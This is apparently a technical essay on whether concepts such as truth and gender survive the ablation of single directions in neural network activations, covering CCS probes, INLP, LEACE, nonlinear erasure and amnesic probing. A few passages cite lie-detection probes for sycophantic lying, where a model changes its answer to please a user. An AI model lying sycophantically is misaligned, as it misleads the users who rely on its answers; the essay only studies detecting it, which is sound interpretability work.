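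√(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

For twenty probes with Gaussian scores and 91% accuracy each, this gives:

| Correlation of the noise within each class | Accuracy of the averaged score |
|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 96.8% |
| 0.9 | 92.1% |

We have to measure this correlation separately for questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no, because the scores all predict the answer, and that alone will make them correlated across all questions.

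Roger argues that supervised training would already have found any better combination. This sets a ceiling for averaged scores but not for majority voting, which is not a linear probe. The argument also assumes that training finds the best probe for new data. Burns and colleagues trained on about 600 questions per dataset, fewer than the dimensions in either of Roger's models, so a supervised probe could easily overfit. CCS optimises a different loss without labels, so a combination of CCS probes could improve on each of them without exceeding the supervised ceiling.

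Roger invited the reader to run the experiment, but nobody in the thread reported doing so. It would be simple to train the twenty probes, average their scores on held-out questions, and compare the result with the best single CCS probe and a well-regularised supervised probe. We would also report the correlations within each class. An ensemble no better than its best member would support the co-author's view that the probes are nearly equivalent, while a large gain would mean that their errors differ.

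### Why does CCS miss the mean-difference direction?

Roger and Mennen also disagreed about why CCS did not find the direction whose ablation makes every probe fail. Roger argued that CCS or logistic regression would find this direction if truth were a linear feature, but that truth is "non-linear in a regular way", which makes both methods bad at finding it. Mennen replied that CCS is not trained to find that direction. For example, a probe that has to output 1 at (1, 1) and −1 at (−1, −1) can use the first coordinate alone or the average of both, with the same loss.

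Mennen is right about this. Even a perfect fit to a perfectly linear feature can give the wrong direction for ablation. In the four-input dataset we began with, regression predicts every label exactly, but ablating its direction still leaves an R² of 0.06, while ablating the mean-difference direction leaves an R² of zero. When another reader asked why logistic regression does not find the direction that contains everything, Roger gave much the same explanation, that a classifier only needs to classify the data correctly, not to make other classifiers fail.

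Still, CCS training normally includes a small penalty on large weights, which favours some accurate directions over others. In Mennen's example, using the first coordinate takes a weight vector of length 1, while using the average takes one of length 0.71. Any such penalty therefore favours the average, which is the mean-difference direction.

The confidence loss has a similar effect. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama-2-7b with each part of the loss separately. On Amazon reviews, the confidence loss alone gave 94% accuracy and the consistency loss alone gave 67%, compared with 93% for both together. The consistency loss did badly even after they blocked the two ways a probe can output 0.5 on every input, by setting its weights to zero or by choosing a direction along which the training data do not vary.

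They concluded that the confidence loss not only prevents constant answers but also favors directions along which the activations vary a lot. A probe can give confident answers only if its scores are large, and weights of a fixed length can produce large scores only along such directions. This may be why Roger's runs with different seeds ended close together. In contrast pairs, the direction with the most variance often reflects truth, but it can reflect something else, as on COPA. Favoring high-variance directions therefore does not reliably lead CCS to the mean-difference direction.

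As a remedy, the CCS co-author suggested sorting the activations into two groups by their CCS predictions and taking the difference between the group means. In the correlated-noise example, the true mean difference points along (1, 0) and the best probe along (1, −0.9). Sorting by the best probe gives group means that differ exactly along (1, 0), even though the probe makes errors. Sorting by the value along (1, 0), which is a less accurate classifier, gives a direction that is about 20 degrees off, and ablating it would leave 35% of the gap between the classes. This happens because sorting by a noisy score also sorts the noise, and here the noise in coordinate 1 is correlated with coordinate 2. The remedy therefore works best when the CCS probe is already close to the best classifier.

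### How many directions does truth take up in newer models?

Later experiments mostly use open models such as Llama and Qwen, because probing requires access to a model's activations. They have found some directions that work for many kinds of truth and others that work for only one.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They added data on lying, including *sycophantic lying*, in which a model changes its answer to match what a user believes. They then ran iterative nullspace projection on the combined data.

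The first five directions were all accurate across different kinds of data. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logic to 100% on a test about insider trading. These five directions are the closest match in a newer model to Roger's twenty probes, and they are evidence of high-correlation redundancy. After removing the shared directions, Ying and colleagues still found others that were accurate for one kind of truth but close to chance for the rest.

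They also used LEACE to erase information about one kind of truth at a time. New probes could no longer classify that kind, but probes trained on the other kinds still classified their own data perfectly. The theorem that one ablation is enough applies to one label on one set of data. If several datasets have mean differences in different directions, it can take as many ablations as there are datasets to prevent separate probes from classifying each one.

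Negation is a simple case of this. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) computed two truth directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B from the difference between true and false statements, one for affirmative statements and one for negated ones. The cosine between them was −0.415. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked false negated statements above true ones in about 92% of pairs. A direction midway between the two reached 0.954 on the negated statements.

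If the two differences have equal length and we ablate this midway direction, a linear probe for both types of statement together would do no better than a constant guess, because the remaining differences cancel. But each difference is about 57 degrees from the midway direction, so 84% of the gap between true and false affirmative statements would remain, and a probe trained only on affirmative statements could use it. Schouten and Bloem found a similar structure in Llama-2-7b, where three orthogonal directions separate statements by their truth, by the truth of the statement without its negation, and by whether they contain a negation.

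Vicidomini also tested how much information about truth a single direction captures. Using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", he compared a full linear probe with the direction along which the true and false versions differ most.

| AUROC on held-out pairs | Single difference direction | Full linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts the model knows | 0.938 | 0.989 |
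| CounterFact, with many obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| Mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

He takes the widening gap to mean that truth takes up more dimensions when the model knows less or the material is more varied. But a full linear probe also scores activations along a single, different direction. The gap could come from noise that the full probe cancels, as in the correlated-noise example. We would have to ablate directions and train new probes to count the dimensions.

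### Do truth probes agree across datasets?

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes trained with logistic regression transfer poorly between tasks. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), directions for correct answers on three sets of questions were nearly orthogonal in five models, with most cosines below 0.17 in absolute value and none above 0.31. The paper presents this as evidence against a single general representation of correctness, because directions for the same concept should align.

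That inference is unreliable for the weights of trained probes. If activations vary only in the first coordinate, probes with weights (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10) make identical predictions, but their cosine is only 0.01. Llama-3.3-70B comes close to this case, since Ying and colleagues estimate that its activations on their data have fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Probes trained on different datasets mostly had cosines close to zero, yet a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The cosine explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the correlation between the probes' scores on the test data explained 98%.

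Mean-difference directions have no component along a coordinate that never varies, so low cosines between these directions would be better evidence that the tasks use different directions.

Some failures to transfer are real, however. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked on the others, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying. They did no better on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so a direction that works for every dataset exists, but training on one dataset did not find it. Transfer to sycophantic lying was also worse after chat training in Llama-70B, where probes trained on four of the kinds of truth reached 0.74 in the original version but 0.62 in the chat version.

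Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions appeared in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks. Instructing a model to judge correctness changed both the directions and how well they transferred. A count of truth directions therefore depends on the layer and the prompt as well as the set of statements.

### Do mean-difference probes transfer better?

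A trained probe cancels the noise in its training data, which can make it less accurate on data with different noise. In the correlated-noise example, the best probe is 98.9% accurate, but its accuracy falls to 70.5% if the correlation between the coordinates changes from 0.9 to −0.9 in new data. The mean-difference direction is 84.1% accurate in both cases.

The recent comparisons do not show this advantage. Ying and colleagues compared mean-difference probes, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the mean difference for noise. They chose logistic regression because it transferred best between kinds of truth. They had also used logistic regression to choose the five layers for the comparison, which may have favoured it slightly.

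In lie-detection tests, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that mean-difference probes were generally the weakest of four alternatives to logistic regression. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes outperformed the mean-difference probe and also worked on statements from other domains. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that logistic regression and support vector machines were more accurate than mean-difference probes, which still did reasonably well. It tested the probes on held-out statements from the same datasets, so it did not measure transfer.

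In these experiments, the noise that trained probes learn to cancel may be similar enough across datasets that cancelling it still helps on new ones. Mean-difference directions are still the right ones to ablate for a given dataset, but there is little evidence that they are the best ones for detecting truth in another dataset.

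## When does information survive the removal of any one direction?

With a two-valued label and a convex loss, removing one direction can leave every linear probe unable to predict the label. Information about the label can then survive the removal of any one direction only if a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can recover it from what remains. Mennen's claim that ablation redundancy measures nonlinearity is therefore nearly right, but the claim that it is not a form of redundancy is true of only some features.

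### The sum of two squares

In Mennen's example, an activation has two independent coordinates, x and y, each with a standard normal distribution. The feature is x² + y², the squared distance from the origin.

No linear probe can predict the feature. Its covariance with x is the average of x³, which is zero because positive and negative values cancel. Its covariance with every other direction is also zero.

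A reader that can square its input does better. Without the activation, the best guess for the feature is its average, 2. If we know only x, the best guess is x² + 1. The variance of x² is 2 and the variance of the feature is 4, so x explains half of the variance and y explains the other half.

Suppose we ablate x. A reader with both coordinates had an R² of 1, and a new reader that uses only y has an R² of 0.5. Since x² and y² are independent, the ablation removed the whole contribution of x². A reader of x alone also had an R² of 0.5 before the ablation, so comparing only the two single-coordinate readers makes y look like a copy of x. Mennen's point was that y contributes as much as x without being redundant with it.

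These data are rotationally symmetric, so ablating any other direction also leaves an R² of 0.5. With 100 such coordinates and a feature equal to the sum of their squares, ablating any one direction would leave an R² of 0.99, even though none of the information is duplicated.

The example has no ablation redundancy under the definition we have used so far, because linear probes fail even before we remove a direction. Mennen was using a broader definition, which allows any method of reading the remaining activations. We also need it for the next examples.

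### A product of two signs

A nonlinear feature does not always survive the removal of one direction. One example has four equally common points, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each labeled with the product of its coordinates. Both classes have mean zero, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess on a convex loss, but a probe that multiplies the coordinates is always right.

If we ablate the first coordinate, only the second remains, and it is +1 half the time in each class, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can do better than guessing.

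If we ablate the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 instead, we keep the value along (1, −1)/√2. That value is 0 for both points labelled +1, and √2 or −√2 for the points labelled −1. A classifier that checks whether the value is zero still labels every point correctly.

Here, the information is lost only when the removed direction is one of the two coordinate axes. Ablation redundancy requires the information to survive every ablation, so this feature lacks it, even though it is as nonlinear as x² + y². Each coordinate is uninformative without the other, a case that information theorists call synergy.

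### One label, a hundred measurements

Now suppose an activation has 100 independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean zero and a variance of 1 in class A and 4 in class B. Because the class means are equal, linear probes again do no better than a constant prediction on any convex loss, although a well-placed threshold on one coordinate classifies 58% of examples correctly.

A nonlinear classifier can use the squared length of the activation, which averages 100 in class A and 400 in class B, with standard deviations of about 14 and 57. A threshold at 185 makes roughly one error in a million. Ablating any one direction leaves 99 coordinates of the same kind, so the error rate stays at about one in a million.

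This time the evidence is repeated, because the label sets the variances of all 100 coordinates and each coordinate is a separate noisy measurement of the label. A classifier can reach 66% accuracy using one coordinate and 93% using any ten. We could therefore split the coordinates into ten blocks of ten and train a separate classifier on each block, all with 93% accuracy.

With the sum of 100 squares, each block of ten would explain only 10% of the variance, and we would need all ten blocks to recover the feature. But in both cases the best decoder computes the squared length, and ablating any single direction barely reduces its accuracy. To tell repetition from separate contributions, we have to test how well parts of the activation predict the feature on their own.

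| Feature | Reader of all coordinates | After the most harmful single ablation | Is the evidence repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | R² of 1 | R² of 0.5 | No |
| Sum of 100 squares | R² of 1 | R² of 0.99 | No |
| Product of two signs | 100% accuracy | 50% accuracy | No |
| Variance of 100 coordinates | over 99.999% accuracy | over 99.999% accuracy | Yes |

### What nonlinearity is needed for

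Even a linear feature can survive the ablation of any one direction if the reader is nonlinear. Let t be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, let the activation be (t, t³), and let the feature be t, the first coordinate. Mennen's proof gives (2.5, 8.5) as the direction to ablate. This leaves values in the proportions 1, −2, 2 and −1 for t = −2, −1, 1 and 2. They are uncorrelated with t, so linear regression fails. But all four are different, so a nonlinear reader can recover t exactly by looking up which t each value belongs to. Ablating any other direction also leaves some information about t, because no nonzero linear combination of t and t³ is the same for all four values.

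For a feature to survive every ablation, its relation to whatever the ablation leaves behind must therefore be nonlinear. For Gaussian activations, this is no different from requiring the feature itself to be nonlinear, because one ablation removes a linear feature completely, as Mennen pointed out. In general, though, whether a feature is nonlinear doesn't determine whether it survives every ablation, as the product shows, or whether a surviving feature is repeated. Mennen is right that x² + y² is not redundant, but the 100 variances have ablation redundancy and are redundant by any ordinary standard.

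### How many directions defeat a quadratic reader?

The product and the variances differ in how many directions we have to remove, and for quadratic readers we can calculate that number. A quadratic reader computes a score from the coordinates, their squares and their products:

b + w·x + xᵀAx

A quadratic reader's average score over a class depends only on the class's mean and covariance matrix, so the argument from Jensen's inequality that we used for linear probes still works. If all classes have the same mean and covariance matrix, no quadratic reader can beat the best constant prediction under a convex loss. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) proves this, along with a version for polynomials of any degree. It also proves a converse that covers cross-entropy, so under that loss, some quadratic reader beats the best constant prediction if the covariances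 differ.

Suppose the two class means are already equal. Class 1 varies more than class 0 along the orthogonal eigenvectors of the covariance difference, Σ₁ − Σ₀, that have positive eigenvalues, and less along those that have negative ones. To make the covariances equal, the smallest number of directions we must remove is the number of positive eigenvalues or the number of negative ones, whichever is larger. We can pair a direction of each kind and keep a mixture of the two in which the differences cancel, so we remove only one dimension per pair.

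In the product example, the class labelled +1 varies only along (1, 1) and the other class only along (1, −1). Each class has one direction in which it varies more, so we can pair the two directions and remove only one dimension. The mixture we keep is a coordinate axis. In the variance example, class B varies more in all 100 directions, so there are no directions in which the other class varies more to pair them with, and we would have to remove all 100.

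### Gender after linear removal

Word vectors contain a good deal of nonlinear information about gender. After one Mean Projection had brought the accuracy of linear classifiers close to 50% on male-biased and female-biased GloVe words, Haghighatkhah and colleagues trained a neural network with one hidden layer, and it still reached 81.6%. The original INLP paper reports a corresponding accuracy of 85.0% after 35 rounds of INLP, so removing 35 directions instead of one gave no extra protection against a nonlinear classifier.

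However, neither method looks for directions whose removal would make a nonlinear reader less accurate. In the product example, the choice of direction determines whether ablation removes all of the information or none of it. We therefore can't tell from these two percentages whether ablating some other single direction would have removed the gender information completely.

One way to search for such directions is to expand the activations first, for example by adding the squares and products of all coordinates as new coordinates. A quadratic reader of the original activations then becomes a linear reader of the expanded ones, so we can apply a linear erasure method. A *kernel* makes such expansions practical by computing dot products in the expanded space without writing out all its coordinates. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) removed one direction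 in the expanded space, then trained a network to turn the result back into an ordinary word vector.

Before the removal, every classifier they tried predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, a classifier with the same kernel as the erasure averaged between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. But other classifiers could still predict gender. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial classifier with the same settings averaged 59%, while one with different settings reached 98%. A network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel they had used for the erasure. They concluded that exhaustively removing a nonlinear concept was still an open problem.

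### Giving the classes equal covariances

We can also reshape the classes instead of removing directions. Quirke and Belrose propose Quadratic LEACE (QLEACE), which shifts and stretches each class until all classes have the same mean and covariance, while changing the data as little as possible on average. In the variance example, it would multiply class A by 1.5 and class B by 0.75, which gives every coordinate a variance of 2.25 in both classes. Because both classes are Gaussian, they would then have the same distribution, so no reader could tell them apart even though all 100 dimensions remain.

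QLEACE requires the label of every input it edits, and applying a different operation to each class can reveal the label. Suppose class A has the value 0 three quarters of the time and is otherwise −1 or 1, while class B is always −1 or 1. Either class can produce a 1 or −1, so the best possible accuracy is 87.5% if the classes are equally large. The variances are 0.25 and 1, so QLEACE would again multiply class A by 1.5 and class B by 0.75. Class A then takes the values 0 and ±1.5, and class B takes the values ±0.75. The variances now match and quadratic readers fail, but a reader that can distinguish the individual values identifies the class every time.

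Quirke and Belrose found that this happens with real images. They erased class information from standard image datasets, trained new classifiers on the edited images, and measured how hard the classes were to learn using *description length*. This is the area under the curve of validation loss against training set size, so a higher number means slower learning. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with standardised pixel values.

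| Description length | Simple feedforward network | ConvNeXt V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 7.14 | 5.09 |
| After LEACE | 8.49 | 5.20 |
| After QLEACE | 11.41 | 1.67 |
| After the label-free variant | 8.94 | 4.92 |

Erasure with QLEACE made learning much harder for the simple network but much easier for ConvNeXt V2, a more sophisticated image classifier. Quirke and Belrose call the second effect *backfiring*. In their training runs on CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt V2 models at first learned more slowly after QLEACE than after any other kind of erasure. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss suddenly fell below that of models trained on unedited images.

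The label-free variant avoids the problem by applying the same operation to every input, so it can't add information about the label. It first applies LEACE and then ablates the directions along which some class's covariance differs most from the average. This leaves part of the quadratic information in place. For ConvNeXt V2, the edited images were slightly easier to learn than the originals. Quirke and Belrose suspected that the ablation had helped training as data augmentation does, but their test was inconclusive. They advise caution with every form of quadratic erasure they tried.

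### Matching whole distributions

Two classes can have the same mean and covariance and still differ in shape. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, therefore look for an orthogonal projection that makes the classes' whole distributions alike. Their method, LEOPARD, measures the difference with the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares how similar activations are within each class with how similar they are between the classes. They measure similarity with a Gaussian kernel, so the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

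The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and the method searches for the best projection of that size. It works better after LEACE has removed the linear information, so the table gives results for the two steps combined. Each accuracy is that of a newly trained neural network.

| | Dimensions kept | Accuracy for gender | Chance | Effect on other information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe words | 125 of 300 | 51.8% | 50% | Correlation with human similarity ratings falls from 0.70 to 0.64 |
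| Biographies in BERT | 150 of 768 | 55.9% | 53.5% | Profession accuracy falls from 80.0% to 65.5% |
| Biographies in BERT | 50 of 768 | 54.1% | 53.5% | Profession accuracy falls from 80.0% to 54.1% |

Removing one dimension from these vectors is enough to bring a linear probe close to chance at predicting gender. To do the same to a nonlinear probe, LEOPARD had to remove 175 dimensions from GloVe and more than 600 from BERT. Gender became steadily harder to recover as the projection kept fewer dimensions, as we would expect if the nonlinear information is spread over many directions. This is much better evidence than the INLP result that the information would survive the removal of any one direction, because LEOPARD searches for the most damaging projection.

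The number of removed dimensions still overstates how much of the space gender occupies, because a projection can only delete a direction entirely, along with everything else that varies along it. When LEOPARD was used to remove information about whether tweets were written in African-American or Standard American English, it kept only 15 dimensions. A network could still identify the dialect with 57.2% accuracy, and accuracy in predicting sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two earlier methods that replace the projection with a neural network did better on both measures, with 53.7% for dialect and 73.9% for sentiment. We also can't tell from the count whether gender resembles the 100 variances or the sum of 100 squares, since both would require us to remove many directions.

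### Three directions and a nonlinear remainder

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) removes information in stages, which shows how much each stage can remove. First, LEACE makes the class means equal. The second stage ablates the two directions along which the class covariances differ most. Together, these two stages remove at most three dimensions from representations that have between 896 and 5,376, depending on the language model tested. The third stage is nonlinear.

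In the earlier product-label example, the second stage would remove both (1, 1) and (1, −1), deleting the whole space, although removing one direction would have been enough. In the example with 100 variances, it would leave 98 coordinates, and a reader using them would still be nearly perfect.

Avitan and colleagues took activations from the middle layers of 13 models and studied three labels: the gender of the person in a biography, whether a response is safe, and sycophancy. After each stage, they trained a new neural network to predict the label. The table gives the average over the 13 models.

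| | Always guessing the majority | After LEACE | After ablating two more directions | After the nonlinear stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

The contrast between sycophancy and gender is especially clear in Mistral-7B. After LEACE, the network could still predict sycophancy with 92.0% accuracy and gender with 85.1%, so both labels had a strong nonlinear component. Ablating two more directions reduced accuracy to 55.1% for sycophancy, which is the majority rate, but only to 81.5% for gender. So, as in the toy examples, some real nonlinear features depend on a few directions, while others survive their removal.

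In each of 60 rounds, the nonlinear stage moves every activation a short distance in a direction that makes the label harder for a neural network to predict, so it has no fixed set of directions to count. It retrains that network every eight rounds. It moves an activation only along directions in which nearby, unedited activations also vary. This restriction assumes that natural activations lie close to a curved, lower-dimensional surface, or *manifold*, and that leaving the surface would damage other information.

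Avitan and colleagues tested the restriction by comparing MANCE with a version that could move activations in any direction. They allowed each version to lower accuracy on a related task, such as predicting professions, by at most three percentage points. MANCE stayed within this limit in 37 of 39 combinations of model and label, and the unrestricted version did so in 30. Accuracy at predicting the removed label averaged 0.0 points above the majority rate with MANCE and 9.8 points above it with the unrestricted version.

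Those averages are somewhat optimistic, because Avitan and colleagues picked the best round for each combination using the same test data they report accuracy on. They also note that a failed probe doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, the network scored 53.9% after LEACE, which is the majority rate and suggests complete removal. But it scored 60.6% after two more directions were removed. Ablating directions cannot add information about gender, so the network must have failed to detect some of it after LEACE.

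## Does the network also lose what the probe loses?

After an ablation, a newly trained probe may no longer predict the label, or the network may behave differently. One can happen without the other because we train the new probe to use whatever information the ablation leaves, while the network's later layers keep their existing weights.

Suppose coordinate 1 is 10 for one class and −10 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. Coordinate 2 is 0.1 for the first class and −0.1 for the second, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The next layer adds the two coordinates. If we ablate coordinate 1, a new probe can still classify perfectly, because the gap between the classes in coordinate 2 is large compared with its noise. But the gap in the sum falls from 20.2 to 0.2. If we ablate coordinate 2 instead, the best probe's accuracy drops to 97.7%, but the gap in the sum only falls to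 20.

In real networks, the later layers are nonlinear, so they may use information that no linear probe can find. They may also ignore information that a probe finds easily, and other parts of the network may make up for what an ablation removes.

### Gender in GPT-2

Roger had met this problem in an experiment before he studied truth. He took activations from between layers 23 and 24 of a 48-layer version of the language model GPT-2 and trained a linear classifier to distinguish sentences about men from sentences about women. After he ablated the classifier's direction, a new classifier still reached 90% accuracy, down from 95%. The same ablation hardly changed the text GPT-2 generated.

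He then tried R-LACE, which searches for the ablation that most harms linear predictors. Ablating the direction it found reduced the accuracy of new classifiers to about 50% and changed the text much more. GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate.

The classifier's direction and the R-LACE direction had a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the R-LACE direction is close to the mean difference, ablating the classifier's direction leaves about 80% of the gap between the class means, which GPT-2's later layers can still use.

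Roger concluded that GPT-2 barely used the direction the classifier found, which separates the genders cleanly. He also concluded that the direction R-LACE found, along which the genders' activations differ most, mattered to the model's output, much like coordinate 1 in the example above. He had at first concluded the reverse because he had swapped the titles of his plots.

Roger's ablation set each activation's value along the direction to the median. A reader asked whether swapping the values, so that "male" activations became "female" and vice versa, would have a larger effect. For a prompt about someone called Ezra, the original model used "he" in all three completions, the model with the R-LACE direction ablated used it in two, and the model with swapped values used it in none. Three completions per model are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that a median value leaves later layers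 without a clear signal, while a swap gives them the opposite signal.

Roger got the same pattern for left-wing and right-wing politics, and similar results in GPT-Neo-125M, a smaller model. But in GPT-Neo, activations had extremely large values along the R-LACE direction, and ablating it damaged the model's abilities on every subject. A large change in behaviour therefore doesn't show that the direction represents the concept. Roger wouldn't bet that R-LACE had found GPT-2's "concept of gender".

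Shauli Ravfogel, first author on both the INLP and R-LACE papers, replied that the discrepancy had surprised their team too. R-LACE began as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal, which turned out to be false for classification. Ravfogel agreed that both methods find correlations, not causes, and that others had constructed cases in which INLP finds directions substantially different from the true ones. But Ravfogel did not think this explained Roger's result, because INLP has to remove many dimensions even on its own training data.

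### Neurons that decode well and neurons that matter

Image classifiers show a similar gap between what a probe can read and what the network needs. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) studied AlexNet and three other networks. For each image class, they divided every layer's neurons into sixteen groups, based on how selective the neurons were for that class and how active they were overall. They trained a linear probe on each group, then switched the group off and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

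The probes did best on highly selective neurons, including those that respond less to the class in question than to other classes. Yet switching off neurons selective for the other classes did not affect whether the network recognised the class. Switching off the group of neurons that were both very selective and very active consistently did the most harm. In one layer of AlexNet, this lowered the correct answer by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking for pictures of bookcases. For juncos, a kind of bird, the drop did not exceed 60 places in any layer.

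Activity probably matters because a probe can give a faint signal a large weight, whereas the network's own weights are fixed after training. The pattern was less clear in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, where switching off other groups also did considerable harm.

### Inferring use from damage

Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses a property for its task by removing the property and measuring how much worse the network performs. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove grammatical and other properties from the last layer of BERT, then passed the edited activations to the part of BERT that predicts words.

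Almost any edit can do some damage, so the experiment included two controls. One removed the same number of random directions. The other gave the correct label back to the network and retrained the word-prediction layer, to check whether losing the label could account for the damage.

The table gives their results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Before any removal, its accuracy was 94%.

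| Property | Accuracy of a linear probe | Guessing the majority | Word prediction after INLP | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (dependency label) | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
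| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could predict where phrases start and end, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to rule out even a fairly strong correlation, but the phrase boundary result shows that a property that a probe can predict may be unimportant to the next layer.

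The large effects are harder to interpret. For grammatical roles, INLP removed 738 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. Giving the correct labels back to the network raised accuracy to only 73.8%, which suggests that INLP had also removed other useful information.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of these experiments with Mean Projection and LEACE, which are more precise than INLP. They removed one direction per class, while INLP removed between 240 and 779 directions. Each cell below gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

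| Removal method | Grammatical role | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean Projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

In two of the three cases, removing random directions did more harm than removing the ones INLP chose, so the damage doesn't show whether BERT uses those properties. Mean Projection and LEACE always did more harm than random removal, but the effects they measured were much smaller. Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags caused a drop of 32 percentage points in the 2020 experiment, compared with 7 using Mean Projection and 4 using LEACE.

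Mean Projection did more damage than LEACE in every column, although both remove the same directions. Mean Projection moves the activations further, and BERT's word-prediction layer can't adjust to the change. So even a precisely targeted ablation can overstate how much a network relies on a concept. The results come from single runs, but INLP differs from the other two methods by far too much for that to matter much.

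The removal method also affects where a property seems to matter. *LEACE* reports a version of the experiment that removes part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time. With INLP, removal did the most harm at layer 6. With LEACE, the effect was mild until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11.

### When removing the answer changes nothing

In amnesic probing, researchers conclude that a network doesn't use a property if removing it does no harm. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tested that inference on a task where the features that determine the answer were known. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "She has a poodle" implies "She has a dog", but adding "not" to both reverses the implication. In the paper's dataset, the answer depends only on how the two nouns are related and on whether the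 context preserves or reverses such implications.

One version of the language model RoBERTa answered 79.8% of the examples correctly. Removing either feature with INLP changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and removing both together changed it by 0.3. Removing the correct answer lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, even though the accuracy of linear probes for that answer fell from 78% to 41%. But in another version of RoBERTa, removing the answer lowered accuracy by 16.5 points.

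Rozanova and colleagues suspected that INLP had removed too few dimensions to have an effect, perhaps because the representation is highly redundant. They argued that the network couldn't be using nonlinear information because the rest of it is linear. But if the rest of the network were linear, it would be a linear classifier with about 78% accuracy on activations from which new linear probes reached only 41%. Either the probes missed a lot of linear information or the rest of the network isn't linear. The standard RoBERTa classifier has a nonlinear hidden layer at this point, so it could be using nonlinear information that INLP leaves behind.

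They also tried the opposite operation, *mnestic probing*, which keeps only the directions INLP has found. As they added the directions for the correct answer one at a time, RoBERTa's accuracy rose sharply, much faster than with random directions. Directions for the relation between the nouns worked nearly as well, while those for the context were not clearly better than random ones. The directions for the answer were therefore close to sufficient for RoBERTa but not necessary. Results with random directions varied widely, and as few as three of them sometimes restored full accuracy.

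### Completeness and selectivity

To interpret an intervention's effect on behaviour, we need to know whether it changed the target property and whether it left other properties unchanged. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) calls these *completeness* and *selectivity*. It scores both from 0 to 1 using separately trained probes, and combines them into *reliability*, their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

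The test uses sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT must choose between "lock" and "locks". The target property is whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural. A selective intervention should preserve information about whether the other noun, "keys", is singular or plural.

They compared methods that remove the property with methods that replace it with its opposite. AlterRep, for example, uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes each activation to the other side of the classifiers' boundaries. FGSM changes the activation in whichever way most increases a neural network's confidence in the opposite answer. The table shows results for BERT's final layer.

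| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (removes) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE (removes) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (replaces, linear) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (replaces, nonlinear) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear replacement methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. The two removal methods were worst in nearly all layers.

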